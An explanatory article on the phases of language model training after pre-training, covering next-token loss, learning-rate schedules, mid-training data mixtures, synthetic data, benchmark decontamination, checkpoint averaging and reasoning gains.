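# Mid-training, post-training and test-time training: what each phase after pre-training does

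## Pre-training and the phases that follow it

Developers train a large language model in several phases. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, papers, reference works and computer code. The later phases change the resulting model, using different data and often a different measure of success. Mid-training continues text prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection to build abilities such as mathematics, coding and reading long documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, or into a system that reasons through problems and uses tools. Test-time training comes last and changes the model while it is working on a particular input.

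The names of these phases are recent, and developers use them inconsistently, especially "mid-training." But the underlying method is much the same in every phase, and it is simplest in pre-training.

### Learning to predict the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (roughly 100,000 entries in many recent models) comes next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

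Pre-training needs no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer: whichever token actually came next. The measure of error is the next-token loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gave to those tokens. AI Engineer's *Pretraining and midtraining*, a teaching page for programmers, gives a formula for it that comes to the following:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln P(w_i \mid c_i;\, \theta)$$

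N is the number of tokens that count toward the score, wᵢ is one of those tokens, cᵢ is all the text before it, and θ is the model's weights.

In the text "The capital of France is Paris.", a model might give the last three tokens, "is", "Paris" and the full stop, probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 1.39 and 0.69, and the loss over the three tokens is their average, 0.77. If more training raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.5, its term drops to 0.69 and the loss to 0.54. The penalty for a token is zero when the model gives it a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss a lot.

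In pre-training, each prediction starts from the real preceding text, even where the model would have guessed something else. The model therefore never has to continue from its own earlier errors, but it does in reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training.

To reduce the loss, the training program takes gradient steps. It runs the model on a batch of text, works out for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

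$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_k)$$

Here J is the loss on the batch, ∇J is the list of slopes (the gradient), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.5000 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0003 becomes 0.4994. Practical methods such as AdamW also rescale each step using running averages of past gradients. These averages are the optimizer state, and developers must decide whether to keep them when they move from one phase to the next. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high and wastes computation if it is too low, so developers usually raise the rate at the start of a run and lower it toward the end.

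### What a base model can and cannot do

A base model is a model trained only to continue text. It can already solve many math and programming problems. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and code along with the weights. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 80.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

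A base model doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a bare question, it may well write four more, because exam papers list questions one after another. It also doesn't reliably stop at the right point, refuse what it should or follow the right instructions. People get useful work out of a base model by arranging the text so that the answer is the natural continuation, typically by putting a few solved examples first.

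Models can score much higher after post-training. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8%, and Olmo 3.1 Think, a later reasoning model built from the same base, scored 96.2%. The difference is not a clean measure of new knowledge, because the two scores come from different test suites and the reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

How much of such a gain was already latent in the base model is a question that runs through the research on post-training. The usual instrument for it is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1 that gives 10% for one attempt and 65% for ten. In practice researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and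 estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem before averaging. With one success in ten attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is one half, since a random five of the ten include the success half the time. A base model can do badly at pass@1 and well at pass@100. Training that turns its rare successes into common ones will raise the first number and may leave the second where it was.

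### One phase after another

Each phase after pre-training starts from the weights that the previous phase produced. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the sequence as nested operations, in which pre-training acts on a model with random weights, mid-training acts on the pre-trained model, and post-training acts on the mid-trained model.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes these phases in a partial rerun of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the generation before Olmo 3. Mid-training loaded the weights and optimizer state from the end of pre-training, at step 1,907,359, reset the update counter to zero, and ran for 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on prompts paired with good answers, started from the mid-trained model. Direct preference optimization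 (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, started from the SFT model. The last phase was two rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check determines the reward.

The phases differ greatly in size. Pre-training used about 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 5.5 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter one. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many. The next stage extended the model's context, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, and used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. For the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 45 days of pre-training, a day and a half of mid-training (two parallel runs, which they then merged), roughly one day of context extension and nine days of post-training. Much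 of the post-training time was spent trying out settings and evaluating the results.

Token counts understate how much computing post-training now uses. Fine-tuning datasets are modest. The Chinese company 01.AI fine-tuned Yi-Lightning on 1.3 million examples and then another 300,000, according to *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). Reinforcement learning takes far more computing because the model has to generate its own attempts, and on long tasks a single attempt can last over an hour. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, taken together, divide their computing. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The estimate comes from outside the two companies, and the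 figures for later quarters are projections. Still, the shift is too large to be explained by rounding, and an open model such as Olmo 3, where pre-training took most of the computing, is a poor guide to how the largest laboratories now divide theirs.

The weights then usually stay fixed during use, but test-time training updates some of them. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried this on image recognition, where a classifier often fails on pictures with noise, blur or fog that its training set lacked. Their program took a single unlabelled picture, rotated it by multiples of 90 degrees, and trained part of the network to predict the angle. This task let the network learn from the picture without a label. After ten gradient steps, the program classified the picture with the adjusted weights and then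 discarded the changes. An online version took one step per picture and carried the weights forward. Both versions greatly reduced errors on badly corrupted images, and the online version gained more.

| | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Mostly web text, with code, papers and reference works | The best of the earlier data, plus mathematics, code, question-and-answer text, instructions and long documents, some of it synthetic | Example answers, comparisons between answers, and the model's own attempts at tasks | The input or task at hand |
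| Objective | Next-token loss | Usually next-token loss | Next-token loss on good answers, then preference objectives and rewards | A loss that the input itself supplies, such as predicting part of it |
| Amount of data | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3 | 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3, plus 50 to 100 billion for long context | Often thousands to millions of examples, plus whatever the model generates | From a single input upward |
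| Learning rate | Peak of 0.0003 or 0.0006 in Olmo 3, falling to about a tenth | Usually falling, to zero in OLMo 2 | Usually well below the pre-training peak; developers find it by trial | Varies by method; 0.001 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues |
| Output | A base model | A stronger base model | An assistant, reasoner or agent | A temporary adjustment, or one that carries over to the next input |
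| Purpose | Broad knowledge of language and the world | Chosen capabilities, and a better start for post-training | Useful and acceptable behaviour, and reliable task-solving | A better result on this input |

### Where the names came from

"Post-training" began as a term inside OpenAI, by Lambert's account, and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI credited a post-training process with improving the model's "factuality and adherence to desired behavior". The term means only that the training comes after pre-training, which may be why it has lasted while the methods changed. In 2022 the standard recipe was to fine-tune the model, train another model of human preferences, and then use reinforcement learning against that preference model. By 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had become central, and in 2026 several developers were training many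 specialist models and distilling them into one.

The term "mid-training" appeared in April 2024 in OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which did not explain it. The post described a custom model for Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Prompting, document retrieval and fine-tuning had not given the model enough knowledge of case law, so OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data and changed every step of training, "from domain-specific mid-training to customizing post-training processes". Lawyers preferred the result to GPT-4 97% of the time. A reader started a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Blog post of April2024*, to ask what mid-training was and whether it meant one fine-tune on top of another. The person who replied could only guess, and wished that OpenAI would explain. Meanwhile, OpenAI's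 *Custom Models*, a form for the same programme, used the phrase "additional domain specific pre-training".

Other developers then used the term "mid-training" for different kinds of training. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) uses it for training the small Phi-3.5 models on multilingual and long texts, which extended their context from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Pre-training for the earlier Phi-3 models already had a second phase, which combined strictly filtered web pages with synthetic text meant to teach reasoning. Microsoft did not call that phase mid-training, though many developers now would. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses the term for a stage that extended the context from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, using a mixture of 30% newly selected long text and 70% material from earlier training.

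At 01.AI, mid-training was the second of three pre-training stages and gradually shifted the data toward complex reasoning and less common languages. The learning rate dropped sharply in the third stage, which used about 12.5% of the tokens and introduced some early instruction data. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) credited the term to Microsoft and OpenAI but used it for the last 5 to 10% of training computation, when the learning rate falls linearly to zero and the data is weighted toward the best web documents and synthetic mathematics. This is much closer to 01.AI's third stage than to its second. They also noted that training in several stages was an old idea. Olmo 3 later made context extension, which Microsoft had called mid-training in Phi-4, a separate stage. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* has since applied the name to a phase of reinforcement learning.

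Sun and colleagues used the term "test-time training" in the title of their 2020 computer vision paper, and language model researchers later adopted it.

### Three attempts to define mid-training

In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize this inconsistency and define mid-training by its function, as a bridge between pre-training and post-training. In their definition, mid-training continues the next-token objective and learning-rate dynamics of pre-training. It strengthens chosen abilities and keeps some general data in the training mix so that the model does not lose the abilities it already had. They also include context extension and the changes to the model's architecture that long contexts require.

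*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines mid-training by technique, as one or more annealing-style phases. Annealing means lowering the learning rate late in a run, usually while switching to better data. The survey groups mid-training practices under data, learning rate and context length. This scheme can be hard to match to a developer's own labels. For example, the survey lists the middle stage of Yi-Lightning, which 01.AI called mid-training, as an annealing stage, but 01.AI lowered the learning rate most steeply in the next stage.

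Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) give the loosest definition of mid-training in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They count any phase between pre-training and post-training, with data that is typically more specialized but still mixed with general text. They add that the pre-training dataset is typically the largest and the target dataset for post-training the smallest. Their own experiments do not always follow this order. In a run of 128 billion tokens, code entered the mixture after only 12.6 billion, so the intermediate phase was several times longer than the one before it. They also left the learning-rate schedule unchanged, which fits poorly with a definition based on annealing.

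The definitions also differ on whether a phase can use reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues require next-token prediction, which excludes it. Liu and colleagues give each phase in their formal scheme its own objective, so their wording allows it.

All three accounts agree that a developer takes a model that has finished its broad pre-training, continues training it to predict text, and shifts the data toward better or more specialized material before post-training begins. Tu and Liu both include retained general data, or replay, in their definitions, and so do many of the recipes that Mo and colleagues collect. A falling learning rate is common but not universal. Some developers count context extension as part of mid-training and others treat it as separate, but the choice seems to make no technical difference.

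### Terms that are easy to confuse with these

Fine-tuning, the broadest of the neighbouring terms, means further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset for a particular use. SFT is one form of it. OpenAI sold fine-tuning to customers as a self-service product from August 2023 and began winding the platform down in May 2026. Fine-tuning and mid-training differ partly in scale. Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions and worked reasoning of the sort that SFT also uses, but within a far larger mixture. Lambert, summarizing how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model, labels one step "reasoning SFT/mid-training" without distinguishing the two.

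Continued pre-training is even closer to mid-training. In the strict sense, it means more next-token training on text from one domain, with little or no general data. Liu and colleagues treat it as mid-training with the share of general data reduced to zero. On this view the two differ only in degree, and the Harvey model is hard to classify because OpenAI's announcement did not give the data mixture. The share of general data does seem to matter. In models of 70 and 160 million parameters, Liu and colleagues found that mixing in general data led to better results in the target domain and less forgetting (loss of earlier abilities) than switching entirely to code or mathematics. However, the mixed runs also introduced the specialized data much earlier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture.

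Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Instructions, examples and retrieved documents go into the input and affect the output only while they are there. Training can move some of that material into the weights. When the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write explanations of its job recommendations, it cut the length of its prompts by 80%.

Test-time compute means any extra computation while a model is in use and, despite the similar name, usually doesn't involve test-time training. The best-known example is OpenAI's September 2024 results for its o1 model, which Lambert reproduces. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose with more computation in training and also with more computation when answering. The second gain came from longer reasoning with fixed weights. Test-time training also adds computation during use, but some of it goes to gradient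 steps, which change the model's weights after it receives the question and before it answers.

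## How mid-training is done: learning rate, data mixture and trial runs

A mid-training run starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), usually the last one from pre-training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Japanese project LLM-jp continued training two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, from their final pre-training checkpoints without changing the architecture or the tokenizer.

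The developers must then decide whether to keep the optimizer state, AdamW's running averages of past gradients. The rerun of OLMo 2 1B kept it. Tu and colleagues distinguish continued pre-training from mid-training partly by its disregard for the old optimizer state. If the averages are discarded, the new ones are based on only a few gradients at first, so the early steps can be badly scaled. Developers usually protect against this with a warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate to its intended value. LLM-jp-4 began mid-training with 2,000 warmup steps, and Olmo 3 used none.

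Developers also have to choose the learning rate at which mid-training starts. Pre-training for the smaller Olmo 3 model ended at 0.00003. Mid-training started at about 0.00021, seven times higher, and the rate then fell linearly to zero. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's report on a reasoning model with about 1 trillion parameters, describes a smaller change. Mid-training started at 0.00002, the same rate at which pre-training had ended, and the rate fell only to 0.00001 over the next 3.4 trillion tokens. A higher rate lets the new data change the model more, but also makes the model more likely to lose what it had already learned.

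### Warmup, stable, decay

Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve throughout pre-training. The shape of the curve depends on the length of the run, so they have to fix the number of tokens in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) removes this constraint. After a brief warmup, the rate holds steady for most of the run and falls only in a final decay stage. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model trained this way, with 43.5 billion tokens in the stable stage and 6.5 billion in the decay. Its developers liked that a short decay can turn any checkpoint from the stable stage into a finished model, and that the start of the decay is a natural point to change the data.

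Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan-Mini*, documented an earlier example in detail. They trained a model of 2.4 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of warmup, 990 billion at a constant rate of 0.01, and 80 billion of annealing. They tried linear, cosine and "1-sqrt" annealing and found that 1-sqrt worked best. It multiplies the stable rate by

$$f(n) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{n-(N-N_a)}{N_a}}$$

Here n is the current step, N is the total number of steps and Nₐ is the number of annealing steps. The fraction under the root is the share of annealing already complete.

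The figures that Hu and colleagues report fit an annealing length of 19,000 steps. With the 1-sqrt function, the learning rate is 0.005 a quarter of the way through, 0.0029 halfway and 0.0013 at three quarters. A linear decay would give 0.0075, 0.005 and 0.0025 at the same points, so the 1-sqrt function makes most of its cut early and spends longer at low rates. Hu and colleagues stopped the decay after 18,802 steps, when the rate was 0.0000522, and held the rate there for the last 772 steps.

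When the learning rate stays high, the weights keep overshooting, which keeps the loss up. They settle when the steps get smaller. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) shows this by comparing three schedules. The WSD run's loss stayed higher during the constant phase and dropped quickly once the decay began. It ended at essentially the same value as the other two, so the advantage of WSD is its flexibility.

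The best length for the decay is less clear. Tu and colleagues summarize experiments by Hägele and colleagues in which longer decays helped, up to about 20% of all tokens, although on a longer run 5% was enough to match a cosine schedule. Hu and colleagues used about 8%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a decay over the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens, or 25%.

### Why the best data comes late

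Developers usually save their scarcest good data for when the learning rate decays, partly because a small dataset makes up a larger share of a shorter training phase. Olmo 3's largest math source has 10.7 billion tokens. Spread through pre-training, it would make up about 0.2% of the text, but in mid-training it makes up almost 11%. Because less training follows, what the model learns from this data is also less likely to be overwritten. Hu and colleagues add that a model can improve quickly on good data as the learning rate falls.

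But text that arrives when the learning rate is close to zero hardly changes the weights, so saving the best data for the end may waste it. The titles of two 2026 papers summarize this concern: *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, by Luo and colleagues, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*.

Index SLM compared cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with the curated data scored best. Cosine with the curated data scored slightly worse than cosine without it. Its developers suspect that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this, but they have not tested this explanation yet.

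*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to find the best point in training to place scarce good data. The researchers measured the finished model's loss on its training batches, in the order it had seen them. A low loss means that the final model retained that batch well. They hypothesized that the good data belongs where this loss is lowest, and in tests on models of 610 million parameters, placing it there could beat spreading it evenly. The best point was not always the end of training or the stretch where the training loss fell fastest.

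Full-scale runs provide weaker evidence because their developers usually change several things at once. Agaram's loss fell when the learning-rate decay began, but the data and the context length changed at the same time, and the developers say they can't separate the causes. *MiniLingua* (2025), about a small model for European languages, attributes a similar drop to better data that is easier to predict. Better data can be only part of the explanation, because Index SLM's loss dropped when only the learning-rate schedule changed.

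Saving good data for the learning rate decay is therefore a reasonable default, supported by some controlled experiments, mostly on small models. The evidence doesn't support the stronger rule that the best data should always come last. It seems to matter that the learning rate is still fairly high when the data changes.

### What goes into the mixture

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, is one of the best documented. Ettinger and colleagues assembled a pool of 2.19 trillion tokens and selected just under 100 billion from it. The following breakdown groups their 24 sources by type.

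| Type of data | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 billion | The best tenth of the pre-training web pages, by quality score (22.4 billion), and a new crawl of mostly scientific and educational sites (5.0 billion) |
| Code | 20.0 billion | Filtered code files (10.0 billion) and Python rewritten by a language model (10.0 billion) |
| Mathematics | 19.2 billion | Synthetic problems, solutions and rewritten web pages |
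| Question-and-answer text | 13.9 billion | Synthetic questions based on Reddit, Wikipedia and other web text |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 billion | Step-by-step solutions written by other language models |
| Instructions | 6.1 billion | Prompts with answers, from the Flan and Tülu 3 datasets |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 billion | A high-quality subset of the pre-training PDFs |

About 58% of the mixture is synthetic, according to the labels in the developers' report. In half of the natural code files, they moved a section from the middle to the end so that the model learns to fill a gap using the code on both sides, as a programmer's autocomplete tool must.

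The instructions and reasoning traces improved the base model, even though they resemble post-training data. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on the mixture with this data and another without it, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The model trained with it averaged 50.7 on their base-model tests, compared with 48.8 for the other, and scored 48.7 on math, compared with 43.1.

The formatting of these examples mattered a great deal. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ettinger and colleagues left these tokens in the mid-training data, the base model began to produce them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K (school math problems) fell from 49.4% to zero. This was mostly because the tokens prevented the scoring program from finding the answers, not because the model had become worse at arithmetic. The final mixture separates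 messages with blank lines and leaves the special tokens for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### How developers make and filter synthetic data

Developers usually make synthetic data by giving a language model an existing problem, web page or program and asking it to produce something more useful for training.

To make TinyMATH, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems. They then produced Python solutions and conversations about them, for a total of 1.14 billion tokens. To make CraneMath, they had Qwen3 rewrite 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, which others had already filtered for quality, into 5.6 billion tokens. A very similar dataset, SwallowMath, already existed, but Llama models had written it, and Llama's licence would have required any model trained on it to have "Llama" in its name.

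The question-and-answer data came from similar rewriting. GPT-4o mini turned posts and comments from academic sections of Reddit into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Another model wrote reading-comprehension questions about passages from Wikipedia.

Filtering is easiest when a program can check the answer. For one set of reasoning traces, the developers generated problems with code, asked OpenAI models for worked solutions, and kept only those whose answers a Python program confirmed. Code also allows some automatic checks. The developers removed Python files with syntax errors, filtered the rest with a style checker, and then had a model rewrite the remaining files once for style and once for efficiency. Cruder filters for other reasoning traces remove empty or truncated answers, heavy repetition and passages in which a model talks about itself.

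Some developers also create examples of recovering from a mistake. Hu and colleagues collected correct and incorrect answers to the same math problems, had a model find the first error in each incorrect answer, and cut off everything after that error. They added an analysis of the error and a transition to the correct solution. Textbooks contain few such examples because authors remove their false starts before publication.

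Microsoft AI used no synthetic data. It took all its mid-training data from its pre-training collection, which excluded text generated by language models. It filtered this collection again and changed the mix to 55% code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else. The developers argue that a model acquires abilities faster by imitating another model, but that these abilities are harder to steer and less robust in long reinforcement learning runs. Avoiding synthetic data requires a lot of other material to select from, and Microsoft AI had 7.4 trillion unique tokens of code.

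### Keeping some of the old data

Most recipes replay some pre-training data to protect earlier abilities, but the share varies widely. LLM-jp-4 drew half of its mid-training data from the pre-training mixture. MiniLingua used 70% ordinary web text and 30% high-quality data during its decay. Tu and colleagues report that Llama 3 also gave new datasets a 30% weight. In Olmo 3, web pages and PDFs from pre-training made up about 27% of the mixture, though some of the code also came from a pre-training source. The best ratio depends on how far the new data differs from the old and how much the developers want the model to change.

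Replay also compensates for weaknesses in synthetic text. Tu and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4 experiments, in which models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more and did worse on tests of knowledge. Hu and colleagues divided training into phases of 40 billion tokens and changed the mixture by no more than 3% between phases, because larger shifts could make the loss jump. They kept instruction data to at most 5% during the stable stage and raised it to about 19% during annealing.

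Replayed data can cause a different problem if the model has already memorized it. Microsoft AI measured how much of each source's recent improvement came from tokens that the model predicted with more than 99% probability. A high share suggested memorization or very repetitive text, so it set a lower cap on how often mid-training could repeat that source.

### Removing benchmark questions

Mid-training data needs careful checking for benchmark questions because it contains many question-and-answer sets, and models appear to memorize most strongly what they see near the end of training. If the data includes benchmark questions, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers.

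The usual method is to search for shared n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or tokens. Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals and looks for them in the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it checks the text on both sides and removes the document if enough of that text also matches. Hu and colleagues used sequences of 20 tokens and removed any document in which more than 10% of the sequences also appeared in a benchmark.

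Much of the leakage in Olmo 3's data came from other researchers' public datasets, including Flan. Some contained complete test or validation sets. To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training on both the original and the cleaned data. The leaked questions substantially inflated some scores, including those on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But the model scored higher on GSM8K after training on the cleaned data, even though the whole benchmark had leaked, possibly because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

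N-gram matching misses paraphrases, as Tu and colleagues point out. It also doesn't catch data that developers write to resemble a benchmark. TinyMATH starts from MATH's training problems, not its test problems, so using it breaks no rule, but a higher MATH score after training on it partly reflects practice for that test. Ettinger and colleagues found an effect they call "overcooking," in which math sources that targeted the benchmarks more closely tended to lower scores more on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

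### Microanneals and integration tests

A developer can't tell from reading a dataset how much it will help, and testing every candidate in a full run would cost too much. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used microanneals, a method from OLMo 2. In the standard version, they mix 5 billion tokens from the dataset they want to test with 5 billion tokens of web text, then train an existing checkpoint on the mixture while lowering the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate can improve a model by itself, so they compare the result with a second run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both runs use the same number of tokens, so the difference shows what the new dataset added.

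The web-only comparison can also show that a source lowers some scores. The Reddit questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered GSM8K from 22.4% to 21.2%. The developers considered 25 mathematics sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. They reported the math gains relative to the checkpoint before annealing, so some of each gain may come from the annealing itself. Measured this way, CraneMath added 18.5 points on MATH. Per billion tokens, TinyMATH added about 11 points, CraneMath about 4 and the natural web pages that CraneMath was based on about 1. The sources that helped most per token were also the smallest, which is one reason the final mixture needs several sources.

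Short tests can underestimate a large source. In microanneals, the score on HumanEval (short programming tasks) rose by 5 points with 5 billion tokens of the rewritten Python and by 13.5 points with 12.5 billion. Microanneals also test sources one at a time, but in a real mixture, adding more of one source leaves less room for the others.

For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues also ran integration tests, training models on candidate mixtures for the full 100 billion tokens. They then gave these models a quick round of SFT to check that the gains would remain after post-training. Over five rounds, the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after SFT rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The true improvement is probably larger, because only the last of the three rounds they report used data cleaned of benchmark questions.

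Two deliberately lopsided mixtures showed how much the sources compete:

| Mixture | Math | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Answering questions in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No math, code or reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No question-and-answer or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Removing math, code and reasoning traces lowered math scores by about 30 points and raised multiple-choice scores by less than a point. Removing the question-and-answer and instruction data improved math and code scores but lowered scores on general questions by 7 or 8 points. The final mixture includes this data to avoid that drop, which leaves math and code scores a few points lower.

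Microsoft AI also uses microanneals to choose proportions, but judges them mainly by the loss on held-out text, not by benchmark scores. *MergeMix* (2026) describes training a separate model for each domain and averaging the models' weights in different proportions. The score of each average estimates what training on that mixture would achieve, so developers can compare many mixtures without a new training run for each. All these methods rely on the assumption that the mixture that does best in a small or indirect test will also do best in the real run. The full-length integration tests depend on it least, but use the most compute.

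### How recipes differ

The 2026 reports differ widely in the length, data and learning rate they use for mid-training. NVIDIA describes its whole run as pre-training, but the final stage serves much the same purpose as mid-training.

| Source | Length | Data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | 100 billion tokens | New mixture, about 58% synthetic | About 0.00021, falling linearly to zero |
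| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 1.26 trillion tokens | Half pre-training mixture, half new material | 0.00015 or 0.0002, constant for five sixths of the run, then 1-sqrt decay to zero |
| Microsoft AI | 3.55 trillion tokens | Pre-training data, filtered and reweighted | 0.00002 falling to 0.00001, then constant at 0.000001 for the last 150 billion tokens |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Decay over the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens | A diverse mixture first, then one selected for quality | 0.00025 falling to 0.0000025 |

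Microsoft AI's mid-training was about 35 times as long as Olmo 3's, though the LLM-jp and Microsoft AI figures include the training that extends the models' context. Some of the difference in length comes from the learning rate, because a model trained at a tenth of the rate needs many more steps to change its weights by the same amount. Microsoft AI's low rates were also deliberate, at least in pre-training, where its developers found that a smaller reduction in the rate gave better results after reinforcement learning.

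### Choosing or averaging the final weights

The last checkpoint of a run is not always the best. Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, especially at a high learning rate, and training on the same data in a different order produces different weights. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging each weight across several checkpoints, which takes almost no compute compared with training.

For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two results. The averaged model, which they used as the final mid-trained model, scored 2.9 points higher in math than the first run and 1.6 higher than the second, and nearly a point higher on science questions. Hu and colleagues averaged the last few checkpoints of a single run and got a more balanced model, though it scored slightly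 lower on some tests such as GSM8K.

Averaging checkpoints can also replace learning-rate decay. At a constant learning rate, the weights move around a good region without settling, and their average lies closer to the middle of it. NVIDIA used this in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) to evaluate the model during the stable phase without running a separate decay each time. The averages scored better than individual checkpoints at first, but the gap narrowed once the actual decay began, and by the end the individual checkpoints could match or beat them. NVIDIA still used an average for the final base model, covering 500 billion tokens of training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it chose among many averages covering between 125 billion and 1 trillion tokens, and again picked one that covered 500 billion. *IronLLM* (2026) describes averaging during pre-training to give later stages a steadier starting point.

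Averaging checkpoints may add little after a long learning-rate decay. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried 22 averages of checkpoints from its annealing stage but kept a single checkpoint, because the averages involved trade-offs between abilities and none gave a decisive gain.

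## What mid-training is used for: reasoning, long context, agents and specialist domains

A mixture like Olmo 3's is meant to improve many abilities at once, so the final scores don't show which data produced which gain. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM (2026) separated the effects for reasoning by adding one subject at a time. They mid-trained seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens each.

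### Reasoning

The mixtures contained general web pages, web text about mathematics and code, some chat, and step-by-step solutions. The clearest comparison is for Granite-3.3-8B, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters. In the table below, the math column averages scores on two years of AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The code column averages scores on two sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry.

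| Mid-training data | Math | Code | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.95 | 2.07 | 22.56 |
| Math | 36.43 | 2.81 | 17.34 |
| Math and code | 44.99 | 10.71 | 19.02 |
| Math, code and science | 48.75 | 10.58 | 29.12 |

Math data alone had almost no effect on programming, which improved only when the researchers added code. Adding science data then raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 10 points. The total stayed at about 27 billion tokens, so each new subject left fewer tokens for the rest of the mixture, yet the math average rose every time. The experiment doesn't show why, but the science data consisted entirely of worked reasoning, which may have given the model more practice at the same skill.

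Math-only training lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 22.56 to 17.34, but this drop is less informative than it looks. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25, and neither model showed much scientific knowledge on this test. A score well below chance probably means that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Even the full mixture raised the score only a little above chance.

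Learning how to answer probably also explains part of the math gains, because worked solutions teach a model to reason at length and finish with an answer, which base models don't reliably do. Mistral-7B's MATH500 score rose from 1.68 to 70.71. Across the seven models, the full mixture raised the math average by 17 to 41 points and the code average by 6 to 11. GPQA-Diamond scores hardly changed or fell slightly in the Llama and Mistral models.

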